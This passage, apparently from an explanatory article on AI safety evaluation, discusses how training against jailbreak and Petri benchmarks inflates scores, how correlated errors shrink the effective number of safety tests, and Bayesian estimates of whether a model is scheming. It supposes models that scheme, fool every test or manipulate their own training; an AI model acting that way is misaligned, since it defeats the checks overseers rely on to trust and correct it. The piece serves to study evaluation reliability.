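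The researchers repeated the experiment with three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each team considerably improved its score on its own test, but the average change on measures it hadn't trained for was close to zero. Improvements carried over better when teams used several benchmarks with different formats. Adding benchmarks may not always solve the problem, however, since developers may eventually train against all of them. In a later trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents optimized directly for Petri ratings and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That may be a real improvement, but Petri was no longer an independent check on it.

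### Ten tests can carry the weight of two

Developers seldom rely on one evaluation. A safety assessment may cite an honesty test, several audits and an examination of the model's internal activity. Good results on all of them may not be separate reasons for confidence, because the evaluations can share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each conclude that a model probably isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong.

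The formula used earlier for panels of AI judges gives a rough estimate of how much correlated errors reduce the effective number of tests. If n equally informative tests have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging doesn't remove the part they share, so it divides the variance by a smaller, effective number of measurements. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent tests. A hundred such tests are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 2. If the correlation were 0.1, ten tests would be equivalent to about 5.3.

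How independent the test results are can change a decision. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, which means odds of four to one that it isn't. Each good test result is twice as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. Ten independent good results would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 4,100. If the same ten results provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent tests, they multiply the odds by about 3.5, and the chance is still about one in 15.

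The formula assumes that all the tests share errors to a similar degree, but tests that rest on the same assumption can produce a different pattern. Suppose a model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one normally has an even chance of passing each test. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming falls from 20% to about 2.5%, and further tests based on the same theory would barely lower it. Reducing the doubt about the theory from 10% to 2% would bring the chance down to about 0.5%. At that point, it is better to spend money on testing the theory than on an eleventh evaluation.

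A commenter on Leike's essay makes a similar argument about research as a whole. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. This correction weakens if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research and reviewing. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers also share biases, so having a person review the work last doesn't make the errors independent.

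One proposal is to borrow a technique from engineering, where safety assessors draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check more easily. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. This would test whether the condensed version kept the important information, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

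The main difficulty is measuring the correlation between the tests' errors. Researchers could calculate it for AI judges because reference labels showed when two judges were wrong together. With a new model, ten good results look the same whether the model is safe or has fooled every test. Planted behaviours can help researchers estimate the correlation. If two tests each miss 30% of the planted behaviours and their errors are independent, both should miss the same behaviour about 9% of the time. If both miss it 25% of the time, the correlation is about 0.76 and the second test adds very little.

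Even this estimate holds only for failures like the planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a future model that learns to manipulate its own training. Seemingly independent studies that did not account for this possibility would then all fail at the same time.
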